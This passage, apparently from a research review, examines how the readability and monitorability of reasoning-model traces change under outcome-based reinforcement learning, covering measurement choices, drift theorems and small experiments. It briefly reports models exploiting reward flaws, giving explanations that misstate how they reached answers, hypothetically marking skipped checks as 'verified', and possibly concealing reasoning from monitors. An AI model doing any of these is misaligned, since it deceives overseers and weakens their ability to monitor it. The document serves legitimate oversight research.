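# How the readability of AI reasoning traces changes as outcome-based reinforcement learning runs longer

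## What outcome training rewards and why readability is in question

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought (CoT), before it gives its answer. The trace can run to many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). In it, the model typically sets up the problem, tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes starts again. Developers teach models to work this way mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. When the score depends only on the final result, the method is called outcome-based reinforcement learning. When a program can check that result automatically, as with a sum or a piece of code, researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

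Outcome-based training does not score the reasoning trace itself. The way a single update works gives reason to doubt that people can still follow the trace after thousands of updates, but whether they can is an empirical question.

### One cycle of training

A widely used version of the method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The training program takes a question and has the current model answer it several times, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the attempts differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question; DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 16. A checker compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a mark, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The program then works out how each attempt did against its own group:

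advantage = (mark − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's marks

Every token in an attempt, in both the trace and the answer, receives that attempt's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, within a limit on how much one update can change. Many training recipes add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model. The updated model then attempts new questions, and the cycle repeats.

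In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that for right-or-wrong marks, the standard deviation in that formula, which measures disagreement within a group, is exactly the size of the training update. The update is largest when the attempts split evenly between right and wrong. When all the attempts get the same mark, the model learns nothing from that question.

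Suppose a model makes four attempts to work out the cost of 15 pens sold in packs of three at $4 a pack.

| Trace | Answer | Mark | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen pens make five packs. Five packs at $4 each cost $20. | 20 | 1 | +1 |
| q15 v3 > 5k, k4 up > 20 fin | 20 | 1 | +1 |
| Fifteen pens at $4 each cost $60. | 60 | 0 | −1 |
| Fifteen pens make three packs. Three packs at $4 each cost $12. | 12 | 0 | −1 |

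The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the correct attempts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. The plain-English solution and the one in private shorthand therefore get the same advantage. The update makes the two wrong attempts less likely even though they are written in good English. Under process supervision, a second model would score each step of the reasoning and could in principle penalize the shorthand. Outcome supervision has no step where this could happen. DeepSeek's recipe also rewarded putting the trace and the answer between the right tags, but that reward doesn't depend on how the trace is worded.

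Recipes that use the original form of GRPO are not strictly neutral between full sentences and clipped notes, even when both earn the same reward, because GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length in tokens. If the shorthand is half as long as the English, each of its tokens gets twice the weight in the update. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identify this as a bias towards brevity among correct answers and towards length among wrong ones, and propose a variant, Dr. GRPO, without it. Short text can still be readable, as the English solution in the table is.

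Equal reward does not by itself turn English into shorthand, because an update can only reinforce what the model has already sampled, and a model that learned its language from human text will seldom produce anything like the second row. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue that this kind of training allows language drift, in which a model's wording or word meanings move away from human usage, but does not in itself cause it. Drift does sometimes occur, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

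### Readability, monitorability and faithfulness

Much of the literature on traces concerns properties that sit close to readability and are easy to confuse with it.

Readability is how well a person, or another model in a person's place, can follow the trace. Researchers more often call it legibility, and Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that they define it inconsistently. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) ask whether a human with the same language abilities as the user could understand the text. They grade it from 0 (gibberish, or in a language other than the prompt's) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). The pen shorthand would score near the bottom. The trace that arrives at $60 would score 4, because the grade doesn't depend on whether the reasoning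 is good. Emmons and colleagues give a separate score for coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the answer.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. In a common test, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a statement that an expert favours answer B. When the model switches to B, the monitor has to tell from the trace whether the hint was responsible. A readable trace doesn't help with this if it works through the chemistry, concludes B and never mentions the expert. Broken fragments that include the words "expert B, go with it" would be easier to monitor, though unpleasant to read. The score also depends on the monitor, since a more capable one can extract more from the same text.

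A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59 (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This explanation was clear and the arithmetic was right, but the model had used a different procedure. The model gave that explanation after answering, but the researchers found the same problem in chains of thought. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote as though it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one with their tools.

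Such inspection is laborious even on short prompts. Emmons and colleagues hold that nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning. Most studies infer it from behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) describes a model asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro. The model correctly compared their hemispheres and answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When the question was reversed, it argued that "south of" has no meaning for places on different continents, and answered no in 126 of 200. Each trace reads well by itself, and the inconsistency shows only when the two are compared.

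Readable text can also mislead about how much individual steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) estimated the importance of each step in a trace by restarting the model from that point many times and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two self-checking sentences looked almost identical, but one left the chance of reaching that answer unchanged while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Language models acting as judges identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best performance the data allowed.

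These properties can change separately during training, which is the practical reason to distinguish them. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 tasks and measured two properties of its traces before and after. They cut the trace short to see how far the model's answer depended on it, and this dependence fell on 19 tasks. They also tested whether an outside model would give the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together, and this sufficiency fell on 17. On a matrix-manipulation task, accuracy could improve while the traces became high-level plans that left out the working. A person could probably still read every sentence of such a plan, so a study that measured only readability would miss the serious decline in coverage.

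### Why the trace matters to its readers

The main concern is safety. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers for each token, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it again. A long enough chain of serial reasoning therefore has to pass through the trace, they argue, which serves as working memory. They add that humans can by default understand what passes through, because models learn from their pretraining text a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do. They call this combination the externalized reasoning property.

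If the property holds, a second system can read the trace and flag a harmful plan before the model carries it out. In practice, when models exploit flaws in their reward functions or manipulate data, their traces often describe it, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack".

Longer reinforcement learning does not change a model's architecture, but it might erode the model's habit of using words as humans do. Korbak and colleagues observe that earlier training methods shaped models almost entirely through data that humans had written or judged, whereas outcome-based training lacks that anchor and may no longer give any incentive for legibility, especially if developers scale it up a great deal. They present this as a risk, and their evidence is not a training curve but older experiments in which language models drifted away from legible English under outcome-based rewards. They also do not treat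 a readable trace as proof of good conduct, because some harmful acts need little reasoning and a model may do the incriminating part internally.

They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them in decisions about training and deployment. One of their suggestions is to go back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, if monitorability degrades. Going back would undo only the last stretch of improvement if monitorability degrades late in a run, but nearly all of the improvement if it degrades in the first few hundred steps and then stops degrading.

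### The courses readability could take

Readability could decline steadily if each update adds a little drift and nothing reverses it. It could also decline and then level off. Bay and Yearick's result suggests one way this might happen: once the model answers nearly all its training questions correctly, the answers sampled for each question mostly earn the same reward, so the updates shrink and the wording changes little, at least until harder questions arrive. Readability could also decline and then recover, most obviously if the developer changes the training recipe partway, but perhaps also if clearer working helps on harder problems. Or it might not change at all, if the habits learned in pretraining are strong enough and shorthand rarely appears in the samples.

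Readability could also improve. A model that starts out writing muddled or skimpy traces may get more answers right when it sets out its steps, and the outcome reward would then favour clarity even though nobody designed it to. Something close to this happened on a geometry task in experiments by Yu and colleagues, where training tended to produce traces with explicit slopes and line equations that an outside model could check.

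Distinguishing these patterns requires measuring readability at many points in one run. Comparing only the start and end cannot tell a steady decline from an early drop that leveled off, or a drop followed by full recovery from no change.

Few published runs measure readability in this way. Changes in monitorability are better documented. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small models through 800 steps and mostly saw a quick gain followed by stagnation or a slight decline. In training on mathematics, the score rose by 0.11 (on a scale from 0 to 1) within the first 300 steps, then stayed below that peak. OpenAI reports an early rise and then little change in two of its large runs. Neither result establishes whether the text became harder to follow, since a monitor may do well on text that is hard to read.

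Emmons and colleagues had another language model grade the reasoning traces of five finished models, counting only problems the models had solved, and found legibility between about 97% and just under 100% of the maximum. These scores make it hard to argue that outcome training always ruins the trace, but they don't show how readability changed during training. Sullivan and Koller come closer to measuring that change by testing how well other models can follow traces after reinforcement learning and after ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples. Their models are small, at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they chose one or two checkpoints from each run for accuracy, so they can compare training methods but can't show how readability changes over training steps.

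## Choosing what to count as training and what to count as readable

A graph of readability against training has no standard unit for either axis. Researchers can measure the amount of reinforcement learning in steps, sampled traces, tokens, computation or distance from the starting model. Switching from steps to tokens within one run keeps the checkpoints in the same order, so it can't turn a decline into an improvement, but it can change the shape of the curve. Suppose readability falls by one point every 1,000 steps and the traces double in length halfway through. The decline is a straight line when plotted against steps, but when plotted against tokens it slows to half its earlier rate and looks like the start of a plateau.

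### Steps, samples, tokens and computation

Most papers measure training length in steps, but not all define a step the same way. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a step is one update to the model, using 512 outputs (32 questions with 16 attempts each). The training program samples 8,192 outputs at a time and makes 16 updates from them, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would be 650 if each round of sampling counted as a step. Developers can also change the number of updates per round. The baseline in *RLEP* (2025) makes 16 updates from 512 samples with batches of 32, or eight with batches of 64. The model learned faster at first with the smaller batches but reached higher final accuracy with the larger ones.

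The amount of sampling inside a step varies even more. *BroRL* (2025) raised the number of attempts per question in each step from 16 to 512 and also raised the learning rate. It compared the new recipe with the old one at equal computation, because a comparison at equal step counts would have meant little.

Two hypothetical runs show how much a comparison of training length can depend on the unit. Both use 16 samples per question. Run A has 2,000 steps of 256 questions and averages 6,000 tokens per sample. Run B has 10,000 steps of 32 questions and averages 8,000 tokens per sample.

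| | Run A | Run B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5 times |
| Sampled traces | 8.2 million | 5.1 million | 0.63 times |
| Tokens | 49 billion | 41 billion | 0.83 times |

By steps, run B is five times as long. By tokens, it is about a sixth shorter.

The number of sampled traces is the best measure of how much feedback the model has received, because each trace gets one score regardless of length. The number of tokens tracks compute more closely, but it should be clear which tokens are counted. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every attempt got the same score and samples more to replace them. In *RLEP*'s tests of DAPO, steps became slower after step 230 because filling each batch required extra sampling. Late in such a run, the model generates many tokens that never contribute to an update.

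Measuring training by computation makes the measure depend on model size. A common rule of thumb counts two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token a model writes and six for each token it trains on. By that rule, run A on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 2.8 × 10²¹ operations. Run B on a model with 70 billion takes about 2.3 × 10²², eight times as many, even though it uses fewer tokens. Computation is useful for comparing budgets, but a plot of readability against computation can't separate the effect of more training from the effect of a bigger model.

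### Distance from the starting model

KL distance measures how far training has moved a model's next-word probabilities from their starting values. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that some training methods move the model further than others, and that a very large distance can indicate a bug. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that without a KL penalty the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and concluded that it was an inadequate measure of the amount of optimization. Those experiments used a learned reward model, so the distance may grow differently when the reward comes from checking answers. If it still grew with the square of the steps, and readability fell in proportion to it, only a quarter of the decline would have happened by the halfway step.

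KL distance is also too close to what the other axis measures. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as KL divergence from human language, which nobody can compute because the probabilities of human language are unknown. Researchers can compute the distance from the starting model, but it also grows with changes that have nothing to do with readability. For example, before training, one of Sullivan and Koller's models tended to answer a question and then keep inventing new ones. Learning to stop accounted for about two-thirds of its gain in accuracy, and that change increases the distance without making any sentence harder to read.

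The KL figure in a training log may not measure distance from the start of the run. DeepSeek replaced its reference model every 400 steps, so its KL penalty measured only movement since the last replacement. KL distance from the original model is worth plotting beside readability as a second outcome. Sampled tokens, reported with the number of updates, are a safer measure of the amount of training. The count should include earlier reinforcement learning, because a run may start from a model that has already had some, as in *BroRL*, where the starting model had been through 3,000 steps.

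### Scores from a model judge

Emmons and colleagues used a language model to score traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage, and tested it by damaging good traces. Encoding the text, rewriting it in a fictional language or replacing words with nonsense cut legibility scores to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Removing steps lowered coverage scores but often left legibility scores high.

Those tests show that the judge catches severe damage. Changes between neighbouring checkpoints may be much subtler, and they are hard to detect when scores start near the maximum. An average of 99% could mean that 4% of traces contain an occasional odd phrase (a score of 3) or that 1% are complete gibberish (a score of 0). The share of traces below a stated score is more informative than the average.

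Changing the judge can move the result as much as training might. When Emmons and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, Qwen3 235B's legibility score fell from 97.3% to 93.6%, while the score for Gemini 2.5 Pro's own traces hardly changed. A laboratory that upgraded its judge partway through a run could mistake a change of that size for drift. To avoid this, it would need to keep the old traces and rescore them all with the new judge. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) also uses an AI judge to score the readability of finished models, so the same caution applies to its results.

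Emmons and colleagues leave out wrong answers because models that fail on hard questions sometimes write confused text, which reflects their ability more than their transparency. This is reasonable for a single finished model, but in a comparison of checkpoints it changes which questions are scored. As the model improves, harder questions enter the scored set. If traces on those questions are messier, average legibility falls even if the model writes about any given question just as before. Restricting the comparison to questions that every checkpoint solves removes this effect, but also removes the hardest questions, so a study should report scores with and without the restriction.

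*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a design that a readability study could copy. It tested small models every 50 steps from step 0 to step 950, with the same questions and token limits each time. The questions included 500 mathematics problems, with eight samples each at four temperature settings (temperature controls the randomness of sampling). An AI judge looked for shifts in reasoning, and its agreement with the majority of human raters was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A study using an AI judge of readability would also need to check it against human raters, preferably on traces from both early and late in the run, because the judge's accuracy may change as the writing does.

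Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their scores because a model could learn to satisfy the judge. Rising scores would then show only that the model had learned to do so.

### The share of text in the intended language

*DeepSeek-R1* divides the number of words in the target language by the number of words in the trace. This ratio takes little compute, needs no judge and means the same thing at every checkpoint, which makes it the most stable of the measures. It is also the narrowest, because it only detects words from other languages. The pen-price shorthand in the earlier example and a string of random English words are both hard to read, but the ratio would not show it.

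A low share doesn't always mean the text is hard to follow, either. A bilingual reader may have no trouble with a trace that switches between English and Chinese. Sullivan and Koller doubt that language mixing always counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too. Emmons and colleagues take the stricter view that a monitor should flag an unexpected switch. Their rubric gives a clear German solution to an English question 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. If a study reports language mixing separately from other unreadable text, its readers can take either view.

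### Whether a weaker reader can use the trace

Roytburg and colleagues measure how well a weaker model can use a reasoning trace. They take a trace that led to a correct answer, cut it off every three sentences, and ask the weaker model to finish the problem given the question and the text before each cut. The weaker model's average accuracy over all the cuts is the trace's first-order transfer utility. A second score measures how evenly the points at which the weaker model first succeeds are spread, and it is low when traces routinely reveal the answer at the start.

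Roytburg and colleagues applied both scores to 84,396 traces from 12 open models. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for first-order transfer utility, and the overall correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39. On competition mathematics, a weak monitor looking for planted errors raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with high transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90, and 0.84 after adjusting for length. On graduate science questions, a correlation of 0.77 disappeared after the same adjustment. The researchers suggest that checking the science traces takes factual knowledge that a small model lacks and can't work out from the text. Mathematics and logic are therefore better test material for a series of checkpoints.

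Trace length is the main problem with using this method during training. Longer traces tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68, so if traces grow during training, the score may rise because the weaker model has more text to work with rather than because the text is clearer. The weaker model is also given the question and can sometimes solve it without the trace. Using the same weaker model and the same questions at every checkpoint keeps that effect constant.

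Sullivan and Koller avoid it by withholding the question. Their readers see part of the trace and predict the model's answer, right or wrong, so traces that end in wrong answers can also be kept. But if a model stopped restating the question at the start of its traces, this method would rate them as less readable, even if someone who had the question could follow them well.

Reward models like the three that Roytburg and colleagues tested can't stand in for a readability test. These models score text for quality, and using one might be cheaper because many developers already have one. On 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, two general reward models had correlations of −0.09 and −0.08 with transfer utility, and a third, which grades individual steps in mathematics, had −0.05. A developer who adds a reward model like these to an outcome reward shouldn't expect it to favour traces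 that weaker readers can use.

### Words that change their meaning

None of these instruments reliably detects semantic drift, in which familiar words take on new meanings. Sullivan and Koller give an example from a small Llama model after outcome-based training on school mathematics, where the trace treats the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog. Every word is ordinary English, so the language share is perfect. The rubric of Emmons and colleagues ignores the quality of the reasoning, so in a sample case a trace that invokes "Newton's law of triangles" gets full marks. A weaker reader may still predict the answer if the arithmetic is right.

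Here the reader can guess what the trace means. It would be worse if a model learned to write "verified" for checks it had skipped, because the trace would look more reassuring than it should and its readability score would not change.

Another weakness of model readers is that they have drifted from human language themselves. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, and average over three readers because three models are very unlikely to have drifted in the same way. This safeguard is weaker if the readers learned from text by models like the one under test, because they may then share its usage. A more direct check would be to ask people what particular terms refer to in early and late traces, and compare their answers with how the model uses those terms.

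### How many traces each checkpoint needs

Unreadable traces may be rare, and rare events take large samples. To compare a rate p₁ at one checkpoint with a rate p₂ at another, the usual approximation is:

traces per checkpoint = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 traces per checkpoint. With only 500 traces per checkpoint, a researcher would expect five unreadable traces at the first and ten at the second. They would miss the doubling about three times in four.

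The number of traces needed is usually higher. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of readable traces, it rises to about 3,900. The formula also assumes that traces are independent, but attempts at the same question tend to be similar. With 500 questions, eight attempts at each and a correlation of 0.2 between attempts at the same question, 4,000 traces provide about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. Using the same questions at every checkpoint recovers some of this loss.

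Testing every pair of checkpoints produces false alarms. Twenty checkpoints make 190 pairs, so at a 5% false-alarm rate nine or ten would appear to differ even if nothing had changed. Fitting one trend to the whole series avoids this and makes better use of the data, but it still describes only one run. Sullivan and Koller trained each model with five random seeds per method, which gives some idea of how much runs differ.

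### What a reported trend should state

For others to interpret a trend and compare it with one from another run, a study should report at least:

- the starting model and any earlier reinforcement learning, with the dose in updates and sampled tokens, and the batch sizes and average trace lengths needed to convert between units;
- the step at which any part of the recipe changed, such as DeepSeek's doubling of the length limit at step 8,200, after which response length jumped;
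- the questions, the number of traces per checkpoint and the treatment of wrong answers;
- the sampling temperature, the token limit and the software or service that ran the model. DeepSeek lowered the temperature to 0.7 in a later training stage because higher settings produced incoherent text, and a LessWrong discussion, *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, concerns illegible traces from DeepSeek-R1 on one hosting service, Targon;
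- the exact judge or reader, its instructions, its agreement with people and how often it flags readable text by mistake;
- the share of unreadable traces at every checkpoint, including step 0, with a margin of error and the number of separate training runs.

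## What theory predicts about drift under outcome rewards

Existing theory offers some predictions about what reasoning traces can become under outcome training, but few about how quickly they change. Sullivan and Koller give the fullest treatment in their October 2026 paper, where they prove three theorems about language drift and test a hypothesis about when it occurs.

### Drift as distance from human language

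Sullivan and Koller describe a model as a set of probabilities. For each prompt x, the model π gives some probability to every possible pair of a trace z and an answer y. Their measure of language drift, KL divergence from human language, compares these with the probabilities of what people would write in response to the same prompt:

drift(π) = average over prompts of Σ P(z, y | x) × ln[P(z, y | x) ÷ π(z, y | x)]

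P stands for human language, and the sum covers every pair of trace and answer. Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows when the model rarely writes what people often write.

The formula is much less sensitive to text that people would never write. Suppose people solving a problem use each of two wordings half the time. A model that uses the first wording 99% of the time and the second 1% has a drift of 1.6, although all its traces are ordinary English. A model that uses each wording 45% of the time and writes gibberish the other 10% has a drift of 0.1.

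Outcome training tends to narrow what a model writes. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes this to the way optimization works, combined with a reward that is the same for every correct solution. A model that settles on one clear way of explaining things can therefore drift a long way by Sullivan and Koller's definition and still be readable.

### The three theorems

Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome training sets no upper limit on drift (Theorem 1). They represent a training run as any sequence of checkpoints whose expected reward never falls. For the proof, they construct a run by mixing the starting model with a model that always writes the same fixed trace for a given prompt, followed by the best answer. As the fixed-trace model's share grows, the expected reward does not fall, and the probability of every other trace approaches zero. Because people would sometimes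 write those other traces, drift approaches infinity.

Sullivan and Koller choose the trace people would be least likely to write as the fixed trace. The proof would also work with the most likely one, because the drift comes from the loss of alternatives. The proof also allows the model to change by any amount between checkpoints, whereas real updates are small and build on the model's own samples. Theorem 1 therefore shows that such drift is compatible with the reward, but not that training produces it.

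Bay and Yearick's result describes the training process more directly. They show that a model learns nothing from a question once all its attempts earn the same reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* shows that a model that is always right stops learning, however it divides its probability among correct outputs. Training would then no longer move its traces towards or away from readable English.

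Theorem 2 shows that drift does have a finite limit under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. The proof splits drift into the distance between human language and the examples, which is fixed, and a term for the model's distance from the examples, which is bounded as long as the model's fit to them never gets worse. The limit may still be enormous, because it depends on the largest ratio between a trace's probability in human language and its probability in the training data. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular fine-tuning run could drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run.

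Under Theorem 3, for any cap on drift, some model beyond the cap earns a higher expected reward than the best model within it. The proof uses a perfect model, which never gives a wrong answer. Because people sometimes do, the perfect model has infinite drift, and every model within the cap earns a lower expected reward. Mixing a little of the perfect model into the best model within the cap therefore raises the reward. The mixture must lie beyond the cap, because otherwise the original model would not have been the best within it. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot both prevent drift and maximize reward.

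However, the drift in the proof can grow without any change in the traces. Suppose that people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever working they write, and that a model writes the same traces with the same frequencies but answers correctly 99% of the time. The model's drift is 0.14. If its accuracy rises to 99.99% and its traces stay the same, the drift rises to 0.60, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

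Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changes in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem, but argue that this would still be drift. On a problem that most people get wrong, human traces mostly lead to wrong answers. A model that kept those traces but gave right answers would be reaching them after bad reasoning, so its words could no longer mean what they used to.

Traces and answers can diverge in this way. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) examined a model that locates objects in images, before and after 500 steps of training that rewarded only the position of the box it drew. The share of test samples in which the box was right but the model named the wrong kind of object rose from 4.01% to 4.98%. The study used the named object as a proxy for the subject of the reasoning and did not grade the traces themselves.

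But a model could also solve the hard problem with correct reasoning that few people would have thought of, written in plain English. That reasoning would count as drift under the definition, but a reader could still follow it. So Theorem 3 does not prove that higher reward must make reasoning less readable. Sullivan and Koller also say they have not established how steeply drift must rise with reward, and none of the theorems involves the number of training steps.

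### The pull towards the starting model

Other work suggests that reinforcement learning changes a model little. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robotics model on picking up a can. They used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and compared it with supervised fine-tuning. The models trained with reinforcement learning improved at the new task while their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Models that improved as much through supervised fine-tuning lost more of their earlier abilities and moved further from the starting model in KL divergence.

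The explanation is that reinforcement learning reweights what the model already writes, while fine-tuning can pull the model towards text from any source. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions, and the two that used the model's own samples changed it less, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. The researchers also prove that, under certain technical conditions, this kind of training converges on the model closest to the starting one among those that always answer correctly.

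Suppose a model attempts the pen-price problem 100 times and gets 60 right, reasoning in English in 59 of those and in shorthand in one. The closest always-correct model drops the 40 wrong answers and keeps the rest in the same proportion, so one in 60 of its traces is in shorthand. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) describes the equivalent for partial success, a model that reweights its original responses only as much as needed to reach the required success rate.

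This model also shows how Shenfeld's result and Theorem 3 can both be true. It never gives a wrong answer, so its drift is infinite by Sullivan and Koller's definition, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.51 in the direction Shenfeld's theorem uses.

Staying close to the starting model offers less protection on tasks the model rarely gets right. Suppose only two of the 100 attempts succeed, one in English and one in shorthand. The closest always-correct model has the same mix of styles as the successful attempts, so it writes shorthand half the time. It is also further from the starting model when successes are rare. The minimum distance for a question is ln(1 ÷ the starting success rate), which is 0.51 at a 60% success rate and 3.9 at 2%.

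Sullivan and Koller reconcile the two bodies of work similarly. If a model can already do a task, training only has to draw out existing behaviour, so it should cause little drift. If the task is new to the model, it has to find new behaviour during training, and they hypothesize that new language arises as a side effect.

The evidence for a pull towards the starting model has other limits. Shenfeld's proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of models, which neural networks may not resemble, and the benchmarks measured abilities rather than wording. Shenfeld and colleagues also say that it remains unknown how frontier-scale models behave.

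### Testing the hypothesis on school mathematics

To test the idea, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Two of the models could hardly solve these problems, so even problems this easy can stand in for novel ones. Sullivan and Koller used DAPO for reinforcement learning and the dataset's worked solutions for fine-tuning. From each of the 30 runs (five seeds per model and method), they took the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on 128 held-out problems.

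Three reader models then guessed each answer from ten partial traces, covering 0% to 90% of the full length. For each training method, a curve shows how often the guesses matched the answer as more of the trace was shown. The readability differences below are the areas between the two curves, and a negative number means traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
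|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Readability difference, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Readability difference, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems before training, if a correct first answer counts even when the model went on to invent more questions. It was also the only model whose traces were no harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, which fits the hypothesis. Lower accuracy does not fully explain the gap for Llama and Gemma, because it remained when Sullivan and Koller chose fine-tuned checkpoints with similar scores.

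They attribute Gemma's smaller gap to the difficulty of the task, because when nearly every attempt fails, the model has little reward to learn from and cannot change much. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp version of this effect in tiny models trained on a puzzle. When the right action was rare, the model in each run learned it everywhere or not at all. The chance of learning it depended on the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action would succeed, and was about even when that number was 35. If novelty does drive drift, its effect may therefore be greatest on hard tasks that the model still sometimes solves.

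Three models are very few to support a claim about novelty, especially as Qwen differs from the other two in many ways besides its starting accuracy. Sullivan and Koller also compare training methods rather than amounts of training. They do not report how readable the traces were before training, so fine-tuning on human solutions may have made them clearer while reinforcement learning left them unchanged. The score also depends on where the useful arithmetic appears in a trace, since a clear trace that starts by restating the problem gives a reader less useful information by the 50% mark.

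The samples are more awkward than illegible. One Llama trace contains "2 - 25 = 23", and a Gemma trace contains "Chicken sausages are 38" twice. A person could follow most of the samples, and Sullivan and Koller say the drift is much less severe than in the worst examples from frontier models.

Sullivan and Koller also had models from the other four seeds read each trace. For Llama and Gemma, models trained with reinforcement learning followed one another's traces less well than fine-tuned models did, with differences of −0.17 and −0.09 for the best checkpoints. For Qwen the result was reversed, with a difference of +0.56. They infer that each Llama and Gemma run had developed its own way of writing. Part of the gap may exist simply because the fine-tuned models had all learned to imitate the same solutions. If the inference is right, a model trained on the same problems from a different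 seed may be a poor monitor.

### How unusual wording could take hold

Novelty might explain when drift happens, but it doesn't explain which wordings spread. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes, which may act together. They include compression, random drift and useless habits that training reinforces by accident. A model might also write filler to break out of a repetitive line of thought, or produce nonsense when two learned behaviours conflict.

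The remaining possibility is deliberate concealment, which 1a3orn doubts for models whose developers do not train on the trace. When answering science questions, OpenAI's o3 used the word "marinade" about 8,300 times as often as it appears in human text. The figure was lower in alignment tests, at about 6,900 times, although there was more reason to hide something there.

A model might compress its reasoning by giving words new meanings or dropping them, because denser text lets it reason in fewer tokens. A right-or-wrong reward does not by itself favour short traces, so the pressure to compress would have to come from length penalties, token limits or biases in the training algorithm. Readability would then depend on how strongly the training setup favours short traces, and should stop falling once further compression starts to reduce accuracy.

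*Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives to compress language* describes a small test of whether training packs more information into each token, which should make the mix of tokens in a trace less predictable. Instead, traces from a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token than those from a version without reinforcement learning. The author considers this weak evidence, partly because models may first shed decorative language and only later start to compress their reasoning. Entropy would then fall before rising, and a comparison of finished models could not detect that pattern. 1a3orn also argues, in *The unintelligibility is ours*, that many terse traces imitate human shorthand rather than a new and more efficient language.

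**Random drift.** Wording might also change at random because nothing constrains it. Different runs would then drift in different directions, as Sullivan and Koller's did. In a simple random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so drift would slow but never stop.

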